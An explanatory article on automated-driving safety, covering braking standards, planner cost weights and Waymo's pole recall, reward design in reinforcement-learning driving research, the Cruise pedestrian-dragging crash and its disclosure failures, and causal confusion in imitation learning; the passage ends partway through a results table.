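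Tests like these can also influence what manufacturers build. A company that made its cars better at braking for stopped vehicles at 70 mph would have risked more phantom braking and more complaints, without earning extra points in any of the three programmes. Making them less likely to brake at that speed would have lost it no points. No public document shows that Ford reasoned this way, and its concern about false alarms would be enough to explain the ACC rule. But the ratings gave Ford no reason to reconsider the rule, and US ratings still don't test ACC.

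Some of the tests have since become harder. In April 2025 the IIHS raised the top speed in its test to 43 mph. Euro NCAP began rating ACC in 2024, and its current protocol includes an approach to a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h (about 81 mph). Euro NCAP has not tested a Mach-E this way, but a car whose ACC ignored stationary vehicles above 65 mph would presumably do badly.

### The federal braking standard

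Almost every new car in the United States now has automatic emergency braking (AEB). Twenty manufacturers that had volunteered to fit it met the last part of their commitment, covering heavier pickups and vans, in 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). But the Mach-Es in both crashes also had AEB. A separate federal rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, sets how well it must work.

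NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024. As the NTSB describes it, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds of up to 62 mph. Between 62 and about 90 mph, AEB must activate, but the standard doesn't specify how much it must slow the car. The same requirements apply at night with low-beam headlights. For pedestrians, the car must avoid a collision at up to about 45 mph. The standard also includes tests for false alarms, such as driving over a steel plate in the road, so a manufacturer can't pass by making its cars brake for everything.

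Under this standard, a Mach-E obeying the 45 mph limit in Philadelphia would have had to stop before it reached the Elantra. The standard requires much less of a car doing 74 mph in San Antonio. To show what AEB might achieve there, the NTSB calculated that a car braking at 1 g from 62 mph must start at least 146 feet (about 45 metres) before a stationary vehicle to avoid it, and that a car braking from 74 mph at the same distance would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. The squared-speed arithmetic used earlier for the Santa Monica crash gives √(74² − 62²), or about 40 mph. The NTSB cites a study of US crash data in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

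That is a large benefit, but the standard doesn't guarantee it. Above 62 mph, a car that began to brake a tenth of a second before impact would apparently comply while losing almost no speed. The NTSB calls the benefit at such speeds speculative. In practice, a system that can identify a stopped car 146 feet away at 62 mph should often do so at 74 mph, unless its designers add a cut-off. A manufacturer worried about phantom braking on fast roads would still have a reason to add one.

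The standard was due to bind most manufacturers from September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. The proposal is open to public comment and not yet final. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay" and found it odd while the government was hurrying self-driving cars onto the road.

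If even 2025 models can't pass reliably, some manufacturers might meet a 2029 deadline by making their systems brake more readily, which could increase phantom braking. But a deadline is also one of the few incentives manufacturers have to improve detection at highway speeds. Whichever date NHTSA chooses, the standard will cover only new vehicles, so it won't apply to the 2022 Mach-E.

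## Cost scores: how a planner weighs what it might hit

The planner in a robotaxi compares many possible paths, whereas automatic emergency braking only decides whether to brake. Most of the differences between the paths are unrelated to collisions. One path may be jerky, another slow, and a third may cross a solid line. Engineers usually turn each drawback into a number, multiply it by a weight and add up the results, and the planner takes the path with the lowest total. The method works only if the numbers are sensible. In May 2024, a Waymo car drove into a utility pole after its software had given the pole a low damage score.

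### Adding up the costs

Planners commonly minimise a weighted sum of safety, comfort and travel efficiency costs, according to *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic* (2026). The planner in *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025) adds a fourth cost for "normative behavior", which roughly means obeying traffic rules.

Suppose a car approaches an object lying in its lane, on a road with a solid centre line. The planner has three candidate paths and scores each path's drawbacks from 0 to 1. The weights in this example are invented.

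| Path | Collision (weight 100) | Discomfort (weight 1) | Delay (weight 2) | Rule-breaking (weight 5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Steer round it, over the line | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Stop behind it | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

The car stops. Now suppose the software classifies the object as harmless and gives this collision a weight of 1. Driving straight on then has a score of 1, lower than either alternative, so the car hits the object. That is the right choice if the object is a plastic bag, but not if it is a pole. The sensors, predicted paths and arithmetic can be correct in both cases.

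The car drives on only if the collision weight falls below 2.5, a fortieth of its proper value. The planner is more sensitive to errors in the smaller weights. If the weight for rule-breaking dropped from 5 to 1.5, the car would cross the solid line instead of stopping.

If the planner is unsure whether a path leads to a collision, it can multiply the collision's cost score by its probability, as in the false-alarm threshold from the Ford cases. If hitting the object has a cost score of 100, a 2% chance of hitting it scores 2. That is lower than the score for stopping, so the car carries on.

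Companies seldom publish their weights, but researchers do. The planner in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) has a weight of 100 for a collision, 10 for passing too close to something, and 1 each for progress and comfort. Every 50 metres of progress lowers the total by 1, so a collision adds as much as 5 kilometres of progress takes away. A planner looks only seconds ahead, so no path can gain enough distance to offset a collision that is certain to happen. But 50 metres of progress is enough to offset a 1% chance of a collision, leaving clearance and comfort aside. These weights may be fine for comparing prediction methods on recorded traffic, but few people would accept a 1% chance of a collision to get 50 metres further in a taxi.

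A planner can avoid such trades by rejecting dangerous paths before adding up any scores. *Mosaic* (2026) describes a planner that first filters out unsafe paths and then scores the rest on time to collision, progress and comfort. A rejected path can't be chosen, however much progress it would make. But the filter depends on which objects the software classifies as hazards, so it could also pass a path that hits a pole classified as harmless.

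### The pole in the alley

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was driving to pick up a passenger in Phoenix. According to The Robot Report, it was in an alley with wooden poles along both sides, level with the road rather than on a kerb, and yellow stripes marking the path for vehicles. As the car pulled over, it hit one of the poles at 8 mph. The crash damaged the car but injured nobody.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles. According to the report, a car could hit a pole or similar permanent object if four conditions all held:

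1. The object was within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between it and the driveable surface.
2. The perception system had assigned a "low damage score" to the object.
3. The object was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over near it.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

A hard road edge is presumably a line on the map that the planner treats like a kerb. Most utility poles stand behind a real kerb, so a car that stays on the road never comes near them, whatever their damage score. In the alley nothing separated the poles from the road, so the score affected whether the car avoided them.

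Waymo updated the software in every affected car by 3 June and the map by 6 June. If all four conditions were necessary, either update would have prevented this crash. The software update seems more important, because it can keep a car from hitting a pole that nobody has mapped properly.

Waymo left the report's field for the cause blank. It also didn't explain in the report what the damage score measured, how the planner used it, or whether perception had recognised the object as a pole. Nor did it say whether engineers had set the score by hand or a network had learned it, so outsiders can't tell what kind of fault this was. If someone entered the wrong value in a table, it was a bug. If a network had seen too few poles standing in roadways, it was probably a limit of ability. If the network had learned to predict some proxy for damage, and the proxy was low for poles, then the system did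 what it was trained to do, and the fault was a mismatch between that training and what Waymo intended. In all three cases, the planner may have worked properly with the score it received.

Phil Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash, thinks that the car correctly classified the object as a utility pole, but that a software setting marked all utility poles as acceptable to hit. He admits that the setting is speculation, and the recall report doesn't confirm that the car classified the pole correctly.

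Koopman also argues that there was no mapping error, since the whole surface of the alley was driveable, and that changing the map was only a workaround. Waymo described the problem to Gizmodo as "a mapping and software issue", and said in the recall report that the map changes would ensure that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles. This suggests that the old map didn't meet them, in which case the missing edge was a departure from the design. But Koopman is still right to call the map change a workaround, because a car shouldn't need a line on a map to avoid a pole that its sensors can see.

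### Why score damage at all

One reason to score how much damage a collision would do is that a car doesn't need to avoid everything. Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues (2018) write in *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles*, a Waymo patent application, that driverless cars often stop abruptly or swerve for paper, plastic bags and leaves that they could safely drive over. A car that can tell a bag from a brick should be hit from behind less often and give a smoother ride.

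The application proposes a classifier trained on sensor readings of objects labelled "drivable" or "not drivable". People could supply the labels, or software could generate them by checking whether vehicles had driven over each object. The car drives over an object if the classifier's confidence that it is drivable exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9. If that confidence were well calibrated, an object that only just passed would have a one-in-ten chance of being unsafe to drive over. The application defines "drivable" as causing no damage to the vehicle, which is a poor proxy for whether hitting an object is acceptable, because a car could crush someone's dropped handbag without being damaged itself.

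This classifier can't explain the Phoenix crash, however, because it would never have assessed a utility pole. The software described in the patent application first removes vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, then anything at least about as tall as the car's bumper. Either Waymo's 2024 software worked differently or the damage score came from another component. The European Patent Office's *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) records that Waymo obtained a European patent a year before the crash, but companies patent many things they never build.

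Foliage is one possible reason to score tall objects too. Overhanging branches and roadside weeds can be higher than a bumper, and a car programmed to avoid all contact with leaves would get stuck in some alleys. If this guess is right, the software had to distinguish tall objects that bend from rigid ones, and it failed to do so in Phoenix.

### How the score got through testing

Koopman asked how a low damage score for utility poles could have survived peer review, simulation and road testing. The four conditions may be part of the answer. A car with the wrong score will usually pass a test that only checks whether it hits the pole, because a correct map, a path down the middle of the alley or a rubbish bin beside the pole would each keep it clear. Suppose one pole in 50 lacks a hard edge on the map, one in 1,000 is in the car's intended path, and half have nothing else nearby. If these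 conditions are independent, a car that scores every pole wrongly will hit only one in 100,000. The recall covers software and maps going back to March 2022, so the error may have been there for two years.

Koopman suspects that the car could have driven down the centre of the alley without trouble, and that pulling over exposed the problem. He concludes that companies must test every mode of operation, including unusual ones. That would help, but checking the scores directly would take less work. If each type of object had a fixed score, an engineer could have printed the list and noticed that utility poles were near the bottom. If a network gave each pole its own score, Waymo could have run it on thousands of recorded poles and examined the lowest results. Neither check requires a near miss. Waymo may have run a similar check, but if so, the check didn't catch the error.

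NHTSA had already opened an investigation that May, after 22 reports of Waymo cars crashing or possibly breaking traffic laws. The day after Waymo filed the pole recall, NHTSA wrote in its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several cars had hit "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". It asked Waymo for the causes and "failure mechanism(s)" of each behaviour.

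The investigation also covered collisions with gates and chains. Government Technology's *After Minor Barrier Crashes, Waymo Recalled 1,200 Robotaxis* (2025) reports that at least 16 low-speed collisions led to a second recall, of 1,212 vehicles. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA closed the case in July 2025, citing both recalls. The fix for gates and chains improved detection as well as avoidance, so those crashes may have had little to do with damage scores.

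### Rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

Outsiders can inspect the cost scores in academic papers, but not Waymo's. Many of those papers use reinforcement learning, which trains a driving policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Training aims to maximize the total reward over a trip, and a reward is a cost with its sign reversed.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews the reward functions in 19 papers, 10 of them in detail, and develops eight "sanity checks" for reward functions. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward function, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

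| Check | Example from driving |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a style of driving instead of outcomes? | 13 of the 19 papers did, for example by penalising lane changes |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept more risk than people would? | All 9 did |
| Does it contain a loophole? | A car could circle forever to collect rewards for progress |
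| Is something missing? | Ignoring comfort can produce harsh acceleration |
| Does it count something twice? | Penalties for collisions and for repair bills overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Is the published description complete? | Only 1 of the 10 detailed cases was |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. The reward function in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' 2017 paper on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and took off 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the crashed car earns about 501 points and the parked car none. Seven reward functions failed this check, though one came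 from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet real-world standards.

The two that passed still accepted a great deal of risk. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross junctions, with a reward of −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and that a car which never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds, or 100 steps. The three outcomes then score as follows:

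crash halfway = 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1

never move = 100 × (−0.01) = −1

success = 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8

Let p be the probability of success. The reward function is indifferent between driving and staying put when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, which gives p = 9.1 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 0.835

It therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one attempt in six. At that rate, the car completes about 5.06 crossings for each crash, plus half of the crossing on which it crashes. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car travels 5.56 × 20 ≈ 110 metres per collision.

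The strictest of the nine reward functions allowed about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, who would therefore have one collision about every 2,000 kilometres. To set the same limit, Isele's reward function would have to require 100,000 successful crossings per crash, so its collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000.

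The comparison is somewhat unfair to Isele and colleagues, because turning across traffic is much riskier than driving an average 20 metres of road. Even good drivers would have a worse record per kilometre if they only made such turns. But the gap is a factor of about 18,000, and the added risk at junctions is unlikely to explain all of it.

Small collision penalties can help early in training, when a car crashes constantly. If each crash carries a large penalty, the car may learn to stay still. *DriveMind* (2025) describes this happening with a reward that only penalised collisions. With another reward, large safety penalties made the car drive too cautiously. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, so the final policy still has to meet the proper standard.

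### Newer rewards

Researchers still use many of the same components. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up rewards for distance along the lane, speed, staying near the lane's centre and how the trip ends. The first two largely measure the same thing, since a faster car covers more distance in each step. The third rewards a style of driving, so a car that leaves the centre of the lane to give a cyclist more room loses points. *SafeAlign-VLA* (2026) also trains on a weighted sum, but one term rewards the car for staying close to a safe example path and away from a dangerous one.

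The choice of reward also seems to affect what a trained system attends to. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) used 50 recorded driving scenarios to compare three models with the same architecture and training data but different rewards. One model gave the planned route twice the share of attention that another did. If this holds more widely, a badly chosen reward could affect which hazards a system attends to as well as how it weighs them.

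*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward function's ranking of trips matches a person's. With no ties, it is the number of pairs of trips ranked the same way minus the number ranked the opposite way, divided by the total number of pairs. People rank success above staying parked, and staying parked above a crash. The CARLA reward ranks two of these three pairs the same way and reverses one, so it scores (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. Isele's reward gets a perfect 1, even though a planner using it would accept a crash on one attempt in six. Exposing that flaw would require including gambles in the ranking, such as 99 successes and one crash, which the measure allows.

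*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) found in a user study that people who used the coefficient while tuning rewards produced more successful policies and reported 30% less mental workload, though they still went through 40 rounds of revision. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) uses an AI coding agent to write the reward, which saves labour but gives people one more thing to check.

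A more basic criticism is that no single total can express what people want from a driver. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) cites Knox and colleagues and proposes ranking the objectives by priority instead of adding them up. This stops a car from trading safety for comfort. But a strict ranking that puts safety first favors staying parked, which is nearly always safest. Designers still have to decide how much risk is small enough to ignore, the same judgment they made when choosing a weight.

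### Whether any of this applies to cars on the road

An engineer at a robotaxi company could fairly object that academic reward functions reveal little about deployed cars. Most of the researchers whose work Knox and colleagues reviewed wanted to test learning methods in a simulator, and nobody was going to ride in a car that used the results. A commercial car's cost function may also be backed up by filters, emergency braking and months of testing. A company would quickly withdraw a robotaxi that crashed every 110 metres.

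The objection is right about the statistics. The finding that seven of nine research reward functions scored a crash above staying parked is not evidence that Waymo's planner does. The Phoenix crash isn't evidence of that either, because the known error was in the score for one object, not in how the planner weighed collisions against delay.

The checks transfer better, because Knox and colleagues designed them to work on any cost function. A regulator wouldn't need a company's source code to use them. It could ask for the planner's total cost in a few standard situations, such as hitting a pole, stopping in front of it and driving round it. It could also ask for the lowest damage score the software gives any solid object. Waymo could probably have provided that score before May 2024. A company whose planner mainly imitates human drivers might have no such numbers.

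## The wrong response to a misread collision: Cruise in San Francisco

Scoring possible maneuvers helps a robotaxi avoid collisions, but it also needs rules for what to do after one, because it has no driver to get out and look. Cruise's cars stopped where they were after some collisions and pulled out of traffic after others. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The Cruise car then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

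Most of the detail comes from a filing by Cruise (2024) to California's utilities regulator, which contains the Quinn Emanuel report and a redacted copy of Exponent's technical analysis. Koopman combined the timelines from both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

### From the crosswalk to the final stop

At about 9:29 p.m., the empty Cruise car and the Nissan were crossing an intersection side by side on a green light. The pedestrian stepped into the far crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Times in the table are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

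| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
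| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over | Rising to at most 7.7 |
| 5.8 | The software detects a wheel fault and begins to stop the car | No more than 7.7 |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | 0 |

The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. The Nissan's driver fled.

### Whether the car could have avoided her

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. A driver surprised at night takes two to three seconds to react, and stopping from that speed takes at least another 1.1 seconds. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts.

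Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have stopped in time if it had commanded braking as soon as the pedestrian landed in its lane. It did so about half a second later and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. The software had classified and tracked her only intermittently since shortly after the Nissan hit her. It eventually braked because it detected something unidentified in the road ahead.

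Koopman's criticism starts earlier, when the car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. It sped up because its model correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Exponent describes the model as based on deep learning, a detail that crash records seldom include. Koopman thinks speeding up may have broken a California rule that drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk must take care and slow down. A violation isn't certain, because the rule also allows "any other action" needed to keep the pedestrian safe.

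The more serious weakness was that the software checked other road users' predicted paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, their predicted paths were already consistent with a collision, but the software did not check whether they might collide with each other, so the Cruise car kept accelerating.

By a rough estimate, if the car had held its speed at 13.5 mph after the pedestrian left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres from the point of impact when she landed, instead of 6.5. It would then have had room to stop, even with the same half-second delay. Cruise staff reasonably called it unrealistic to expect a car to foresee her being thrown into its lane, but the fact that someone beside it was about to be hit was reason enough to slow down.

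### How the software chose to pull over

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's response to a collision depended on who or what else was involved, where the impact was, and how severe it seemed. Exponent fills in some of the steps:

1. Detect contact, by checking whether the combined sensor readings exceed a threshold.
2. Put the other party in one of two groups: motor vehicles and large objects, or vulnerable road users and small objects. Anything unclassified goes in the second group.
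3. Use the object's track just before contact to place the impact at the front, rear, left or right of the car.
4. Estimate the severity from the likelihood of injury, and choose a response.

Cruise redacted most of the details of how these factors combine. In this crash, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road.

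The error came in step 3. Just before contact, the pedestrian was so close to the bumper that the lidar could detect only one leg, bent up and out towards the next lane. The track therefore didn't match her real position, and the software recorded a side impact.

Even then, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. In a blog post, Cruise called the map error a contributing factor but "not a leading cause". That seems to understate it, because on Exponent's description, a correct map would probably have kept the car stationary despite the misread collision.

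Pulling over is a sensible rule after a minor collision because a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks other people and may be hit again. Koopman notes that stranded robotaxis had already brought Cruise heavy criticism in San Francisco. Engineers call the goal of pulling over a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but pulling over does not reduce risk if someone is under the car.

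A side impact makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since a pedestrian who hits the side of a car can fall in front of its rear wheels. The software had already classified the woman as a vulnerable road user, and it still had the car pull over. This suggests that Cruise's design allowed a car to drive on after hitting a person with its side, at least when the collision seemed mild. If so, the rule was dangerous even when the software located the impact correctly. The redactions make this impossible to confirm.

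### Signs that someone was under the car

Several signals did not fit a minor side impact. The anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel went over her. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left-side camera from the impact until the final stop, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. Two seconds into the pullover, traction control activated because her body resisted the car's movement.

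The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. The Quinn Emanuel report, as quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024), explains that the wheel was on the pedestrian's leg and that a diagnostic check misread the difference as a failed speed sensor. Cruise had programmed the car to travel up to 100 feet to find a place to stop, so the wrong diagnosis probably spared her worse injuries. The resulting stop, which Exponent calls immediate, took three seconds.

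Each wheel signal has an ordinary explanation, such as a slippery patch or a bad sensor. The recent collision should have made those explanations much less convincing, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a sensor fault produces this kind of mismatch on one drive in 10,000, and a trapped person produces it half the time. In normal driving, the chance that someone is under the car might be one in a million. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a mismatch means a trapped person:

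(0.000001 × 0.5) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.5 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.5%

Now suppose the car has just hit someone, and the chance that the person is underneath is one in 50:

(0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.0001) ≈ 99%

The same reading should indicate a broken sensor in the first case and a trapped person in the second, but Cruise's diagnostic apparently did not account for the collision a few seconds earlier.

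### Competing explanations

According to Exponent, the root cause of the second movement was a perception failure, in which the software mistook the collision for a side impact. This explanation implies that Cruise needed better sensing close to the car and beneath it. The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams also discussed a rapid perception fix to help the cars detect pedestrians underneath them or beyond the area closest to the car. By the test used throughout these cases, the misreading was a limit of ability, because Cruise wanted the software to locate the impact correctly.

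Better sensing would have prevented this dragging, but a car's body will always hide some of the road around it, and no sensor detects everyone. Cruise's car relied on a single estimate of where the impact was, made just after its tracking had become unreliable.

Koopman puts more weight on a missing requirement. He argues that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath it. He also argues that a brief wait for a remote operator is justified. In this crash, remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already moving again.

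As with the braking threshold in the Ford cases, whether the car should wait depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should wait whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds one in 10,000. After a collision with a pedestrian, the chance is almost certainly higher than that. Waiting is dangerous on a fast road, where another car might hit the stopped one, and Cruise's second group also included unclassified objects, so its cars would sometimes have waited after hitting something like a traffic cone. But collisions with pedestrians were rare. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts five in the Cruise records that the agency reviewed. Stopping for a few minutes after each would have blocked very little traffic.

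A related explanation is that the car failed to become more cautious when it lost sight of her. The Autopian, a car website, compares this to lacking object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when hidden. Koopman similarly says the car acted as if it had forgotten a pedestrian was nearby.

The harm came from the software losing track of the pedestrian's position. Exponent found that losing the "pedestrian" label made no difference to the response after the collision, because the software treated an unclassified object as a possible person anyway.

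The remedy would be for the software to keep a person it has lost track of in its model of the scene, within an area that grows with time. The software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact, when she was about 2.5 metres ahead. If it had kept that position and assumed she could move at up to 3 metres per second, it would have placed her within a metre of that position at impact. By the time the car stopped, the radius would have grown to about 6 metres and the area would have included the road under most of the car, so the software could not have ruled out that she was underneath.

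That uncertainty helps only if a rule makes the car stay still because of it. Koopman's requirement could work without any memory of her position, because the collision alone is reason enough to check. It also protects against sensor errors that nobody has anticipated. The missing requirement therefore seems the most useful explanation, although better sensing and memory would shorten the car's wait.

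It also places part of the gap in Cruise's design. The software classified the collision and acted on that classification, with no apparent step for checking how reliable it was. It is hard to believe that Cruise's engineers would have approved of a car driving on after hitting someone without first locating that person, but no public document shows that they considered the question before the crash.

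### The recall

Cruise filed a recall of 950 driving systems on 2 November 2023. It updated the collision detection software and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. The filing doesn't explain how the update would have kept the car still. Cruise may have improved how the software locates an impact, or programmed the car to stay still after more kinds of collision. The omission matters because the second change would protect people in many more situations.

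In the filing, Cruise estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in three and a half months and 100 million in about three years. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case" on 3 October, when he and the chief operating officer decided to keep the fleet running. Cruise finished its estimate on 26 October and paused driverless operations the same day, two days after California suspended its permits.

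The recall dealt only with what the car did after the impact. NHTSA had opened its investigation on 16 October to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, a question closer to Koopman's complaint about the car's acceleration. The agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. It noted that the cars had taken avoiding action in all five pedestrian collisions, but did not say whether they should have been going more slowly beforehand.

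### What Cruise told people

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging. In a meeting to prepare for a call with NHTSA, Cruise's deputy general counsel called it the "biggest issue". Yet nobody from Cruise mentioned it on the call. Cruise had planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions, but the employee showing it had a poor internet connection, so NHTSA's staff did not see it clearly or in full. They learned of the dragging from a copy of the video that Cruise sent later that day.

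Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written crash reports to NHTSA, although the Standing General Order requires a description of what happened after a crash. It added the information to the third report, in November, at GM's urging. Cruise told journalists that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian, and continued to say so for hours after senior staff knew otherwise.

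California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It cited the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure, at a meeting on 3 October, to disclose the pullover. Cruise maintains that it played, or tried to play, the full video there, while the department says the footage ended at the first stop. A forensic check of the presenter's computer couldn't establish which account was right. Vogt and other senior staff later left, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its workforce. Koopman argues that the handling of the disclosure, more than the crash, was the main reason Cruise had to stop operating.

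Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) is harsher, arguing that Cruise misled the public and at some point did so intentionally. He also points out that the law firm's clients included GM, and that its report contains almost nothing about GM's role. Cruise redacted even the number of cameras on the car from the report.

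These limits also affect the technical findings, because Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise and could not guarantee that they were accurate or complete. The Quinn Emanuel report repeats a Cruise blog post's claim that this was the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving. That claim looks doubtful because NHTSA's review of Cruise's records found three pedestrian collisions with injuries. The two counts may cover different periods or kinds of driving, but nobody has publicly reconciled them.

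Exponent's work still deserves some trust, particularly where its findings are unfavourable to its client. It reported that prompt braking could have prevented the impact, and that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking what had happened. Its conclusion that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too deserves closer scrutiny. The reaction times it used come from published research, but Exponent measured them from the moment the Nissan hit her, and a careful driver might have slowed down earlier, when she stopped in front of the Nissan.

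The episode also shows how much seeing the original evidence matters. On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise showed the same video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials over a connection that worked. Cruise's staff again didn't mention the dragging, but the officials noticed the car move, asked to see the video a second time, and asked whether the woman was underneath.

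## Driving learned from examples: when no written rule can be inspected

Exponent could explain why the Cruise car pulled over because Cruise's engineers had written the steps it followed. Some newer driving systems have few written steps. Their makers train a large neural network to reproduce recorded human driving, and its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers that nobody can read as rules. If a car with such a system runs a red light, investigators may find no instruction about red lights to examine.

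### Learning to drive by imitation

In imitation learning, a network learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The simplest form is behavioural cloning. Engineers record what a car's cameras show at each moment, X, and what the human driver does with the wheel and pedals, A. Training then adjusts the network, π, to minimise

average of ℓ(π(X), A)

where ℓ measures how far the network's action is from the driver's. This objective contains no traffic law and no penalty for a collision. It favours safe, lawful driving only if the recorded drivers were safe and lawful.

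A network can meet its training objective by copying habits its makers don't want. Suppose seven in ten recorded drivers roll through a stop sign at 5 mph and the other three stop. A network that picks the most common behaviour will cross the line at 5 mph, and one trained to minimise squared error will cross at the average, 3.5 mph. If the makers wanted a full stop, both results are wrong. They could delete the rolling stops from the training data, but they would first have to write a rule defining a rolling stop.

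A network can also rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks trained on the same drives. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake only when the light is on. When that network controls the car, the light stays off because nobody else is pressing the brake, and the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The network trained with the dashboard masked drives better, even though it has less information.

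The first network treats the brake light, an effect of braking, as its cause. In the paper's notation, ordinary training estimates p(A | X), the probability of an action A given the recorded observations X. Driving requires p(A | do(X)), the probability of that action if someone sets X from outside. Switching on the brake light by hand would not make a human driver brake, so that experiment would expose an error that recordings alone may not reveal.

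The easiest way for a network to predict a driver's next action is often to copy the previous one. Suppose a car records ten frames a second and its driver starts or stops braking once every ten seconds. Repeating the previous frame's action then matches the driver in 99% of frames, but a car that did only this would never begin to brake. It would still score higher than a network that judged the road and matched the driver in 97% of frames.

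De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input for several standard control tasks, including the video game Pong, where the action appeared as a small number on the screen. With the number visible, the network predicted unseen expert play more accurately but scored lower when it played. Their paper also reprints results by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's recent positions.

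| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
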